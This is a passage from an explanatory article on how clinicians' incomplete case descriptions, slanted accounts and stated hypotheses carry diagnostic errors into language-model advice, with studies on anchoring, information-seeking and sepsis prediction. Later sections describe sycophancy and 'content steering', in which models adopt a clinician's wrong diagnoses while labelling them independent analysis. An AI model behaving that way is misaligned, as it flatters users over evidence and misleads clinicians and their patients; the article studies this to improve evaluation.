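# How clinicians' errors spread into AI diagnostic advice, and how to measure it

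## How clinicians and AI models share a diagnosis

Diagnosis means finding the condition that explains a patient's complaints. Clinicians have long consulted colleagues and books to do this, and many now also consult a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in prose. The model works only from the information someone enters, and by then that person has chosen which facts to mention and has often formed a suspicion and begun to plan treatment. If the suspicion is wrong, the model's advice can repeat the error and appear to the clinician to be a second opinion.

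### From findings to a plan

The US National Academies' report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a loop. Clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis, and then gather more. They take a history, examine the patient, order tests and consult other clinicians, in whatever order the situation allows. The working diagnosis may be a single condition, but more typically it is a list of conditions that could explain the findings, called the differential diagnosis and usually ranked by likelihood. Clinicians use the list to choose next steps, such as a test, a treatment or a referral, and then add, remove or reorder conditions based on the results.

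Clinicians often treat before they are certain of a diagnosis. They try to reduce uncertainty enough to make a good decision, and the patient's response to treatment gives them new information. But once only one or two candidate diagnoses remain, the National Academies committee wants a further check, which it calls verification. Clinicians check whether the leading diagnosis accounts for the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether one diagnosis is enough. The committee thinks this check matters most before a risky test or treatment.

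The example used throughout is invented. A 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden, tearing chest pain. A nurse measures his blood pressure in both arms and finds it much lower in the left. He has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, but nobody in the department knows that yet. The clinician suspects a heart attack, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, and plans to give blood thinners, a normal part of heart attack treatment. These drugs could kill a man whose aorta is tearing, because they hamper the clotting that limits a bleed.

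A sound differential diagnosis for this man includes both a heart attack and a tear in the aorta. The blood pressures in his arms help to distinguish them, because a tear can block the branch of the aorta that supplies one arm, and a heart attack usually doesn't. The next step is a scan of the aorta to settle the question before anyone gives a blood thinner. A clinician who checks the heart attack diagnosis against every finding will have to explain the blood pressure in the left arm.

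### How clinicians go wrong without AI

Many diagnostic errors begin with a first impression that nobody revisits. *Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015) describes a real patient, a 61-year-old man with burning pain and numbness in his left foot. His doctor diagnosed peripheral neuropathy, a nerve disorder. Over the next two months the man made six more visits, to the same doctor and to urgent care, with much the same complaint. Each time the clinicians kept the diagnosis and referred him to a foot clinic, which he never attended. When he finally went to an emergency department, his lower leg was dusky and had no pulse. A main artery in the leg was completely blocked, and he lost the leg above the knee.

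Etchells separates two faults here. Premature closure is the failure to consider other diagnoses after forming a first impression. The first doctor did not consider arterial disease, although studies have found it in about 15% of primary care patients with foot pain. Anchoring is the tendency to stay with the first impression even as new information comes in. In this case, the pain kept getting worse on one side only, which is unusual for a neuropathy. Each fault makes the other more likely, because a clinician who has stopped considering other diagnoses tends to ask questions that confirm the first one. Asking this man about his other foot would have told the doctor more than asking whether the painful one tingled, since both neuropathy and arterial disease can cause tingling.

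A colleague's guess, written into a case description, can shape a clinician's first impression. Etchells cites a randomised trial in which physicians read a scenario about a patient with chest pain. Those whose version mentioned that another doctor suspected coronary heart disease were 10% more likely to name it as their own initial impression. The trial did not involve a computer.

Something similar seems to happen in ordinary emergency care. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) analysed 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018 by patients with congestive heart failure who arrived short of breath. The cause could have been worsening heart failure or a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse typed in a reason for the visit, which named heart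 failure in 4.1% of visits. After adjusting for differences between patients, the study found that physicians tested for a lung clot in 8.8% of those visits and 13.4% of the others. When they did test, they did so about 15 minutes later if the nurse's note named heart failure.

The follow-up data suggest that patients whose note named heart failure were about as likely to have a clot as other patients, so the note was not a good reason to order fewer tests. Physicians diagnosed fewer clots during the visit itself when the note named heart failure (0.08% against 0.23%), but by 30 days the share of patients with a diagnosed clot was about the same in the two groups, at 1.2% and 1.1%. The clots were probably present at the visit, and physicians found them later. The study has limitations, most of which Ly and colleagues acknowledge. Nurses did not assign the wording at random. Patients may have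 blamed their heart failure when talking to the nurse and then again to the physician, and the records lack some signs that a physician would consider, such as coughing up blood. The 30-day comparison is also too imprecise to rule out a small real difference. The study describes its results as "consistent with anchoring", and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

Anchoring does not explain every missed diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has helped inconsistently. The clinician in the dissection case might have anchored on the heart, or might never have learned what unequal blood pressure in the two arms can mean. If the problem is missing knowledge, a well-informed adviser could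 help a great deal, which is one good reason to consult a model.

### How much harm diagnostic error does

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) gives the most-cited American estimate, which is that 795,000 people die or are permanently disabled each year because of diagnostic error, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. For 15 dangerous diseases, the researchers multiplied the number of new cases a year by the share that clinicians miss or diagnose late and by the share of those patients who are seriously harmed as a result. They then extrapolated to all diseases. The estimate leaves out harm from unnecessary tests and from treating conditions that would never have troubled the patient.

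In an editorial in the same journal, *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) argue for a lower number. The main estimate counts secondary as well as primary hospital diagnoses and assumes that missing either does equal harm. They prefer the study's more conservative figure of 549,000, which counts only primary diagnoses. They would also say that errors contributed to the harm rather than caused it, because a patient whose diagnosis came late might have died anyway. The safer reading is that diagnostic errors contribute to serious harm in roughly half a million patients a year. That is still a very large number, although Newman-Toker and colleagues put the risk of serious harm from a misdiagnosis below 0.1% per visit.

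The study's figures for individual diseases are relevant to the man with chest pain. Clinicians miss or delay the diagnosis in about 1.5% of heart attacks, compared with 35.6% of aortic aneurysms and dissections, which the study counts together. The second figure is highly uncertain (21.0% to 51.7%). Heart attacks are also about 13 times as common, so a clinician who first suspects a heart attack is being reasonable and will usually be right. The danger is that the clinician won't reconsider when a finding doesn't fit.

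### What goes into the model and what comes out

An LLM generates a reply to a text called the prompt. In diagnostic work, the prompt contains a question and an account of the patient, which a clinician may have typed or software may have drawn from the electronic record. The reply can be a differential diagnosis, next steps, an explanation, or all three. Researchers usually give the model a vignette, a written patient case that stands in for a real encounter. Sánchez notes that an LLM supplies an interpretation, unlike older instruments such as the laboratory analyser, which supplies a number for the clinician to interpret.

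Facts and opinions both reach the model as words in a prompt. "Blood pressure lower in the left arm" and "probable heart attack" can both shape the reply, and nothing about the format ensures that the model will treat the first as evidence and the second as a guess that needs testing.

How much of the clinician's opinion the prompt contains depends on how the clinician and the model work together. The loosest arrangement is free use, in which the clinician asks whatever comes to mind, in any order and with as much detail as time allows. A busy doctor might ask for the right dose of a blood thinner in a heart attack without asking about the diagnosis. Because that question already contains the diagnosis, the reply may be accurate about heart attacks but useless for a patient who is not having one.

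A hospital or research team can instead decide in advance whether the clinician or the model answers first. If the model goes first, it receives the full case without any clinician's opinion, and researchers can record its output as a model-alone answer. A clinician who has already written down an unaided answer, meaning a diagnosis and plan made before seeing any output, can then compare the two. Without an unaided answer, the clinician is more exposed to automation bias (accepting a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs), because the model's list becomes their first impression.

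In the remaining arrangement, the model answers after reading the clinician's view. This resembles a conversation between colleagues and lets the model object to a particular plan, such as giving blood thinners before a scan. But the model may also take the clinician's diagnoses or next steps into its own supposedly independent answer, a risk that *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) calls content steering. In all of these arrangements the clinician still decides, and the joint answer is the clinician's final diagnosis and plan after using the model.

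### How far clinicians and hospitals use these tools

Most doctors in the United States now use AI at work, and a minority use it to diagnose. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports an American Medical Association (AMA) survey in which 81% of physicians said they used AI in their work. The most common purpose, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care. For "assistive diagnosis", 17% reported using it, up from 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024, according to the AMA's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*.

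The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* notes that participation was voluntary, so doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. "Assistive diagnosis" could also include software that reads scans, which is a different kind of AI. But the 17% figure probably understates how often a model's output affects a diagnosis. A doctor who looks up the standard of care for a heart attack might not call that diagnostic use, yet the search assumes a diagnosis and may make the doctor more confident in it. O'Reilly cites OpenEvidence's own estimate that 40% of US doctors use its AI tool daily, which answers their questions from the medical literature.

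Hospitals are at an earlier stage. According to Lopez and colleagues, health systems already use LLMs to take patient histories and pull together information from the record, and they and vendors are beginning to deploy LLMs for diagnostic support, including differential diagnoses and test planning. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) observes that the usual argument for such systems treats the model as a second reader. The paper disputes buyers' common assumption that a second check can only reduce error. A second reader helps only to the extent that it errs on different cases from the first, and a model that starts from the clinician's notes may err on the same ones.

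### Where an error can enter or survive

The man with the torn aorta could be given blood thinners because of several different errors, and a better model would prevent only some of them. The clinician might type "58-year-old man, sudden chest pain" and leave out the arm pressures, an important clue to a dissection. Or the clinician might include the pressures but add a hypothesis, "probable heart attack, about to start blood thinners", and the model might then rank heart attack first and list the same drugs among the next steps. Even if the model names dissection, it may abandon that diagnosis when the clinician replies that the pain is typical of a heart attack. Finally, the outcome depends on how the clinician uses the model's reply, since they may skim past a correct warning or order the drug after reading a mistaken "I agree".

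## Incomplete case descriptions and errors in the record

Suppose the clinician types "58-year-old man, sudden chest pain, what should I do?" and the model lists heart attack as the most likely diagnosis. That answer is reasonable given the description, but it is wrong for this man. This is an input error, meaning that the case description was already incomplete or wrong when it reached the model. A model with more medical knowledge still wouldn't have a blood pressure reading that nobody entered, though it may be more likely to ask for one.

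Input errors can arise during the examination or when someone writes the prompt. The nurse might never measure the pressure in the second arm, so the difference between the arms goes unrecorded. She might measure both, but the clinician, suspecting a heart problem, might leave the readings out of the prompt because they seem irrelevant. Someone might enter the right-arm reading twice, so that the prompt describes equal pressures. Or the prompt might include every fact correctly but be worded to favour one explanation: "Smoker, father died of a heart attack, sudden chest pain, sweating. Left arm pressure low, cuff probably loose."

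A question from the model would fix only some of these errors. "Have you compared the pressures in both arms?" recovers a reading that the clinician left out, and may prompt someone to take the reading if nobody has. It does little about a reading that was typed in wrongly, because the clinician will probably check the same chart and confirm it. The slanted account already includes the information the model would ask for, so the model has to give the low reading more weight than the clinician did.

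### Models with part of a case

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested how 21 models handle incomplete cases, using 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages, with everything from the earlier stages still in the conversation. They had to propose a differential diagnosis early on, then choose tests, then give a final diagnosis and a treatment plan. Medical students marked the 16,254 responses against the manual's answers.

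The models did worst on the differentials, where failure rates often exceeded 80%, and best on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports in its summary, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, that every model's accuracy on the final diagnosis was above 90% when it had all the relevant facts. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on a single answer too early, when a physician would keep several open.

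The 80% figure exaggerates how inaccurate the responses were. A response failed unless it included every correct condition and no incorrect one, so a list missing one rare disease counted the same as a list that was entirely wrong. The study also reports a more lenient measure of accuracy, on which the differentials scored about 21 percentage points below the final diagnoses. This gap could reflect the additional facts available by the final diagnosis, or the change in task from listing every plausible condition to naming the condition, which may be easier. The researchers left the models' optional reasoning modes off and did not give the cases to any clinicians for comparison.

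The high scores for final diagnosis, by contrast, need to be corrected downward. Mass General Brigham points out that the models received the next batch of facts whether or not their differential was any good. In an emergency department, if dissection isn't on the differential, nobody orders the scan, and the model never receives the findings that would have led it to the right diagnosis.

Even with little information about a case, a model may still diagnose more accurately than a doctor. The clinical reference and news service epocrates reports on a study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in which reviewers compared an LLM with attending physicians on 76 emergency cases without knowing whose answers they were reading. At triage, when the least information was available, the model gave the correct diagnosis or something close to it in 67.1% of cases, against 50.0% to 55.3% for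 the physicians. The model's lead was largest at that stage, which suggests that scarce information also lowers physicians' accuracy, perhaps more than it lowers the model's.

Still, the facts at triage are few because nobody has gathered more. A clinician's prompt may be short because the clinician has already decided what is relevant, and then the missing facts are more likely to be the ones that count against the suspected diagnosis. A model that does well with few facts could do badly when those facts have been selected to fit a suspicion. The order of the facts may also matter. Hager and colleagues tested LLMs on 2,400 real patient cases in a simulated clinic and, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), found that the models' performance depended on the amount and order of the information they received.

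### Whether a good model would ask

One objection is that a good model would reply to the incomplete prompt with questions instead of an answer, as a human consultant would on the telephone. The questions would cover what the pain feels like, whether it spreads to the back, and whether blood pressure is the same in both arms. If models do this reliably, a clinician's omissions add a minute of typing and have little other effect.

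In the preprint *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested how well 32 models request information in 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case ran for three rounds, from the first outpatient visit through the first week on the ward to the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, the model received a short scenario and could then request more information, one item per turn, within limits. When it stopped, it had to commit to a diagnosis, a set of alternatives and a treatment.

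The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Models requested about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and about 26% in the last, where several requested one or two items and then answered. The information they didn't request included genetic results that determine which treatment a patient should have. Models that requested more information also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. But stronger models may both request more and reason better, so forcing a weak model to request more might not raise its score by much.

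In 323 pairings of a model with a case, the first-round diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of them (65.6%) the final diagnosis was still not fully right. Braitsch and colleagues read this as anchoring. The percentage is weaker evidence of anchoring than it seems, because the last round required a more exact diagnosis than the first, down to the genetic subtype. Only 11.6% of the final diagnoses were wholly wrong, so most of the lasting errors must have been scored as partly right.

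The models also varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial errors and Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B, a smaller open model, corrected one of 14. Newer models generally did better, and developers have since released stronger ones, so 68% is not necessarily the best that current models can do. The objection is therefore partly right, and it will probably become stronger each year.

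Some errors from incomplete case descriptions will remain however good the models become. In the experiment, the researchers told the models to request information, and every result was available. In practice, a busy clinician may ignore a model's question, or answer "pressures fine" from memory. A clinician who asks only for the dose of a blood thinner gives the model little reason to ask about the diagnosis. The explanation that comes with an answer is also little help in detecting that the model asked too few questions. Braitsch and colleagues scored the written reasoning of 17 models with a rubric designed for clinicians. They found that 91.1% of the samples reached the level that the rubric's users regard as high quality, although the typical model got little more than half the marks in the exercise.

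### What patients leave out

The best evidence on how real people describe a case to a chatbot comes from members of the public. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked each to imagine themselves in up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to say what kind of care they needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

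The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. These users did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, and were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care.

Only some of that loss is input error. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The fall from about 95% to about 70% occurred before or while the model answered, and the further fall to below 35% occurred because people did not use what the model told them. To investigate the first fall, the researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more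 symptoms later, some because the model asked and some unprompted, and the other nine never did. Several users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limit the reply in the same way as a clinician's question about a dose.

The models also made their own mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. So some of the fall to 70% would have occurred even if users had given complete accounts.

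The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. One of its authors, a general practitioner, argues in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* (2026) that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain, though the article gives no figures for those systems. Newer models very likely ask better questions, but that doesn't mean people answer them better.

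### True facts with a slant

The evidence on slanted accounts comes from simulation. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) used 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A separate LLM played the patient. In the standard version, the patient gave a full and neutral account. In the slanted version, the patient still left nothing out but favoured a wrong answer, emphasising the facts that fitted it and playing down those that didn't. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested had to choose one of four options.

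All six models were less accurate when the patient's account was slanted. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.8% to 65.8%. The weakest models lost the most accuracy, with GPT-3.5 Turbo falling from 64.0% to 25.0%, the same as guessing. Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's preferred answer. This is weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy, because with three wrong options a third of random errors would match that answer anyway, and the researchers had deliberately picked the most plausible wrong option.

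Instructions to separate the patient's opinions from the facts helped little and inconsistently. Passing the finished conversation to o1-mini, a second model built for step-by-step reasoning, worked better, raising accuracy by roughly 10 to 39 points for most of the models. This suggests that the slanted conversations still contained the decisive facts and that the first model had weighed them badly, although o1-mini may also just be better at exam questions.

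The simulated patient also stuck to the mistaken belief throughout, so the design cannot separate the effect of slant from the effect of a stated hypothesis. Simulated patients are a doubtful substitute for people. When Bean and colleagues reran their own trial with an LLM as the user, the simulated users' success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to that of the real users.

Both studies concern patients, so their percentages are not rates for clinicians. A model still has only the prompt to go on, whoever writes it. Clinicians would leave out less by accident, because they are far more likely than members of the public to recognise that unequal arm pressures are a finding. But they also have more definite suspicions about the diagnosis. Etchells described how doctors who have stopped considering other diagnoses ask the questions that confirm the first one. A prompt written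 in that state of mind might omit the facts that point to a different diagnosis, yet read well enough that nothing seems missing. This is a plausible guess, but none of these studies measured how often clinicians omit or play down a decisive finding when they write to a model.

### How a suspicion settles into the record

In all the experiments so far, the LLM was talking with somebody. But an LLM that compiles a patient's record for a hospital may have nobody to question.

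A guess can come to look like a fact when clinicians repeat it in the record. The emergency clinician writes "probable heart attack" for the man with chest pain. The doctor who takes over copies the line but drops "probable". "Heart attack" then appears in the ward's list of current problems and in the next summary. By evening the record contains the diagnosis four times, and nobody has looked at the evidence since the first entry. A model that reads the whole file receives four statements with nothing to mark them as copies of one opinion, while the arm pressures appear only once, in a nurse's table of vital signs. How often this misleads LLMs in practice is not well established. A single line may be enough to mislead human readers, if Ly and colleagues are right about the triage notes that named heart failure.

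A record can also reveal a suspicion that nobody wrote down, because clinicians order tests based on what they suspect. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, separate the decision to order a test, which expresses a clinician's judgement, from the result, which describes the patient's body. The two can give opposite indications of a patient's risk. They cite earlier work on white blood cell counts in which patients with a normal result from a test at an unusual hour had worse three-year survival than patients with an abnormal result. The timing was a sign that a clinician had been worried enough to order the test in the middle of the night.

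Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained a prediction model on hospital bills to find out how much it could learn from such signs alone. The bills covered 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. They listed what staff had ordered and done by the end of the first day, along with basic details of the patient and the hospital, but contained no test results or vital signs. Such models are usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The billing model's AUC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the best published model with access to full records. For readmission within 30 days, the figures were 0.71 and 0.77.

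So a model can come close to the 2021 state of the art by what the paper calls "looking over the shoulders" of clinicians. The comparison is rough, since the published model came from two hospitals and a different set of patients. It also doesn't prove that the full-record model worked the same way. But a high score is no evidence of independent insight until someone has ruled this explanation out.

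In the chest pain case, the clinician orders troponin, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle. The result is normal, which should make the clinician doubt that the patient is having a heart attack. But a model that has learned to associate the order with heart attacks may still give a high risk score because of the order, and the clinician may take that score as support for the original suspicion.

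### Sepsis prediction

Hospitals have already had a version of this problem with sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic records, released a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis from data in the record, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a regression formula, much simpler than an LLM, and its inputs included antibiotics.

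A clinician suspects an infection, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. These actions enter the record and raise the model's sepsis risk score. Some hours later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, and an evaluation that compares the score with the criteria counts the higher score as a prediction, even though it reflects what the clinician already suspected. Researchers call this label leakage, because the model's inputs contain information about the answer it is supposed to predict.

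Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the Epic model's accuracy depended on clinicians having already recognised the problem, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, each time with an earlier cut-off. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as the moment of recognition.

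| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly the same rate as among all patients, so clinicians learned almost nothing from an alert at that stage. An alert could also have helped most at that stage. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of those tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria.

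Some of the fall has other causes. Early in a stay, the record contains less for any model to use. Each patient's score was also the highest the model had produced before the cut-off, so patients with only a few hours of predictions had fewer chances of a high score, which may help explain a result below 0.5. Other hospitals got better results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that earlier validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, with Kamran and colleagues' strictest test at the bottom. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had published on the model's benefits to patients. In the same article, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said only that she and her colleagues "suspect" some of the data encodes clinicians' suspicion.

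Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals tune on their own past patients, though more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis. For the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians acted, depending on the site. The new model therefore provides information that clinicians have not yet acted on, and the collapse that Kamran and colleagues found is not inevitable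 in such tools. Most of its alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

### When the label is the mistake

Even the improved figures use a definition of sepsis that depends on clinicians' decisions. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics around the same time. If nobody suspected the infection, the patient is labelled as free of sepsis, however ill they were. A model that flagged that patient would be marked wrong, and a model trained on such labels would learn not to flag similar patients. The second Epic model is trained on this kind of label, and according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), its inputs still include the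 drugs and procedures that patients have received.

The label can also be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes drawn from eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis. A model could therefore flag sepsis several hours before the definition is met and still be later than the clinicians.

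With ordinary diagnoses, the label may be wrong. If doctors treat a man's aortic dissection as a heart attack and he dies of it, his record may permanently list a heart attack. A model trained on that record is given his tearing pain and unequal arm pressures as an example of a heart attack. Similar errors could enter training data on a larger scale from the Veterans Affairs records that Ly and colleagues analysed. A model trained on the diagnoses physicians made during the visit would learn that a lung clot is about a third as likely when the triage note mentions heart failure. Training it on the diagnoses known by 30 days, when that gap had almost closed, would remove most of the error. This works only if patients survive long enough, and come back, for someone to find the clot.

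## How a clinician's stated hypothesis changes the model's answer

Now suppose the clinician types in a complete case description, including the tearing pain and the pressures in both arms, and then adds, "Probably a heart attack, I'm about to start blood thinners. What do you think?" The prompt contains enough facts to suggest an aortic dissection, along with the clinician's opinion that it is probably a heart attack.

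*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of general practice trainees in Germany, found that they typically worked out their own diagnosis before using an LLM to verify or challenge it. One trainee said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." That trainee was worried about the model influencing the doctor, but the doctor can also influence the model.

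### Measuring the clinician's influence

To measure content steering, Lopez and colleagues count how many of the clinician's diagnoses and next steps appear in the model's own analysis after it has read them, and subtract the number that appear in the model-alone answer:

steering = (clinician's items in the answer after exposure) − (clinician's items in the model-alone answer)

Suppose the clinician lists heart attack, unstable angina (reduced blood flow to the heart without lasting damage) and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). Without that list, the model outputs dissection, heart attack and a lung clot, so the overlap is one. Given the list, it outputs heart attack, dissection, unstable angina and pericarditis, which raises the overlap to three, so the steering is two diagnoses.

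The subtraction is needed because two competent readers of the same case will agree on many diagnoses. Heart attack belongs on any sensible list for this man, and the model would have named it anyway. In the main experiment by Lopez and colleagues, models that had not seen the clinicians' reasoning shared at least three diagnoses with the clinicians in 65.8% of runs. Without a model-alone answer, all of that agreement might be mistaken for the clinicians' influence.

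Shared mistakes can mislead in the same way, because models also anchor on their own hypotheses. In one of the blood cancer cases that Braitsch and colleagues used, a model inferred that the patient had HIV because he was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, two drugs against infection. It kept Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, as its diagnosis for the whole first round. Doctors also routinely give those drugs after chemotherapy or a transplant, and the more likely diagnosis was a lymphoma that had come back. If a clinician had suggested Kaposi sarcoma, the mistake would have seemed to be copied from the clinician, although the model could make it without help.

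An LLM can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so one pair of answers proves little. Researchers have to run each version of the prompt many times and compare the averages.

Even then, the overlap count shows only how much the model's answer changed. A model that adopts a correct diagnosis from the clinician scores the same as one that adopts a wrong diagnosis. The count also doesn't measure order. In the example, dissection dropped from first to second, which leaves the count unchanged but might affect which test the clinician orders first. A study therefore also has to check whether the correct diagnosis is on the list and how high it ranks.

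### When the model should move towards the doctor's view

Steering is related to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. A careful clinician can discount open agreement such as "You're right, this is a typical heart attack". Steering is harder to notice because the model returns the clinician's own items under a heading such as "independent analysis". Lopez and colleagues distinguish the two for this reason. The paper suggests that anchoring on the user's input and eagerness to agree may both come from training designed for consumer chatbots, though its experiments did not test this.

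The model is sometimes right to move its answer towards the clinician's hypothesis. If the clinician reports that a second measurement found equal blood pressure in both arms, or that the ECG shows the pattern of a blocked artery, the model has new evidence and should revise its answer. A bare opinion can also be evidence, because the clinician has seen the patient and may be reacting to something nobody typed in, such as how the patient looks or describes the pain.

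How much an opinion should count depends on how much more often clinicians give it when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that from the facts alone the model should put the odds of dissection against heart attack at 4 to 1, or 80% if those are the only two candidates. Suppose also that, among patients with findings like this man's, clinicians suspect a heart attack in 90% of those who are having one and in 30% of those with a dissection. The clinician's opinion is then three times as likely if the man is having a heart attack as if he has a dissection, so the odds of dissection fall to 4 to 3, or about 57%. If the clinician never looked at the arm pressures and relied on facts already in the prompt, the opinion adds less information and should change the model's answer less.

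The man needs a scan before any blood thinner whether the probability of dissection is 80% or 57%. The drug is dangerous enough that he would need the scan at a much lower probability too. So the model can reasonably rank heart attack higher after the clinician suggests it, but it has no good reason to drop dissection from the list or to repeat the plan to give the drug.

### Early tests with exam questions

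Researchers first tested biased prompts on multiple-choice questions. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, introduced BiasMedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a sentence to each question to imitate a known cognitive bias. One version described a recent patient with similar symptoms who had turned out to have a disease listed among the wrong answers. GPT-4 was the most resistant of the six models, while Llama 2 70B and PMC Llama 13B, a smaller model trained on medical text, were affected the most.

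Those models are now several generations old, and the multiple-choice format limits what such tests can show. A model that must pick one option can only be right or wrong. In practice, a model writes a list of diagnoses and a plan, and it could name the correct diagnosis while still recommending the clinician's dangerous drug. The study by Zuo and colleagues, in which simulated patients slanted their accounts towards a wrong answer, has the same limitation because it also used multiple-choice questions.

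### A clinician's reasoning added to difficult cases

Lopez and colleagues tested open-ended answers. They started with 78 Case Records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between January 2024 and January 2026. Each describes a real patient, usually a difficult case, and then an expert discusses the case and works towards the diagnosis. A clinician removed 17 as unsuitable, mostly because nobody could have reached the diagnosis from the opening description alone. The researchers cut off the text of the remaining 61 before any expert reasoning began.

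Each model then answered every case under three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received expert context, meaning the diagnoses that the journal's experts had considered, including the correct one, and the tests that led to it. In the third, it received misleading context, which the researchers made by deleting the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replacing the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. In one case of pernicious anaemia, a failure to absorb vitamin B12, the misleading context still listed infections, blood cancers and autoimmune disease, and its plan was to give high-dose steroids and antibiotics, send the patient home with iron tablets and order a full-body scan.

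The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, or 21 variants counting the different reasoning settings. Each variant answered each case 20 times per condition. They instructed each model to complete its own analysis before considering the clinician's input and not to mimic the clinician. An LLM can't really follow the first instruction, because the clinician's list is already in the prompt when the model starts writing its analysis.

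With expert context, the model's answers moved closer to the clinician's. The share of runs in which the two had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share in which they had at least three next steps in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

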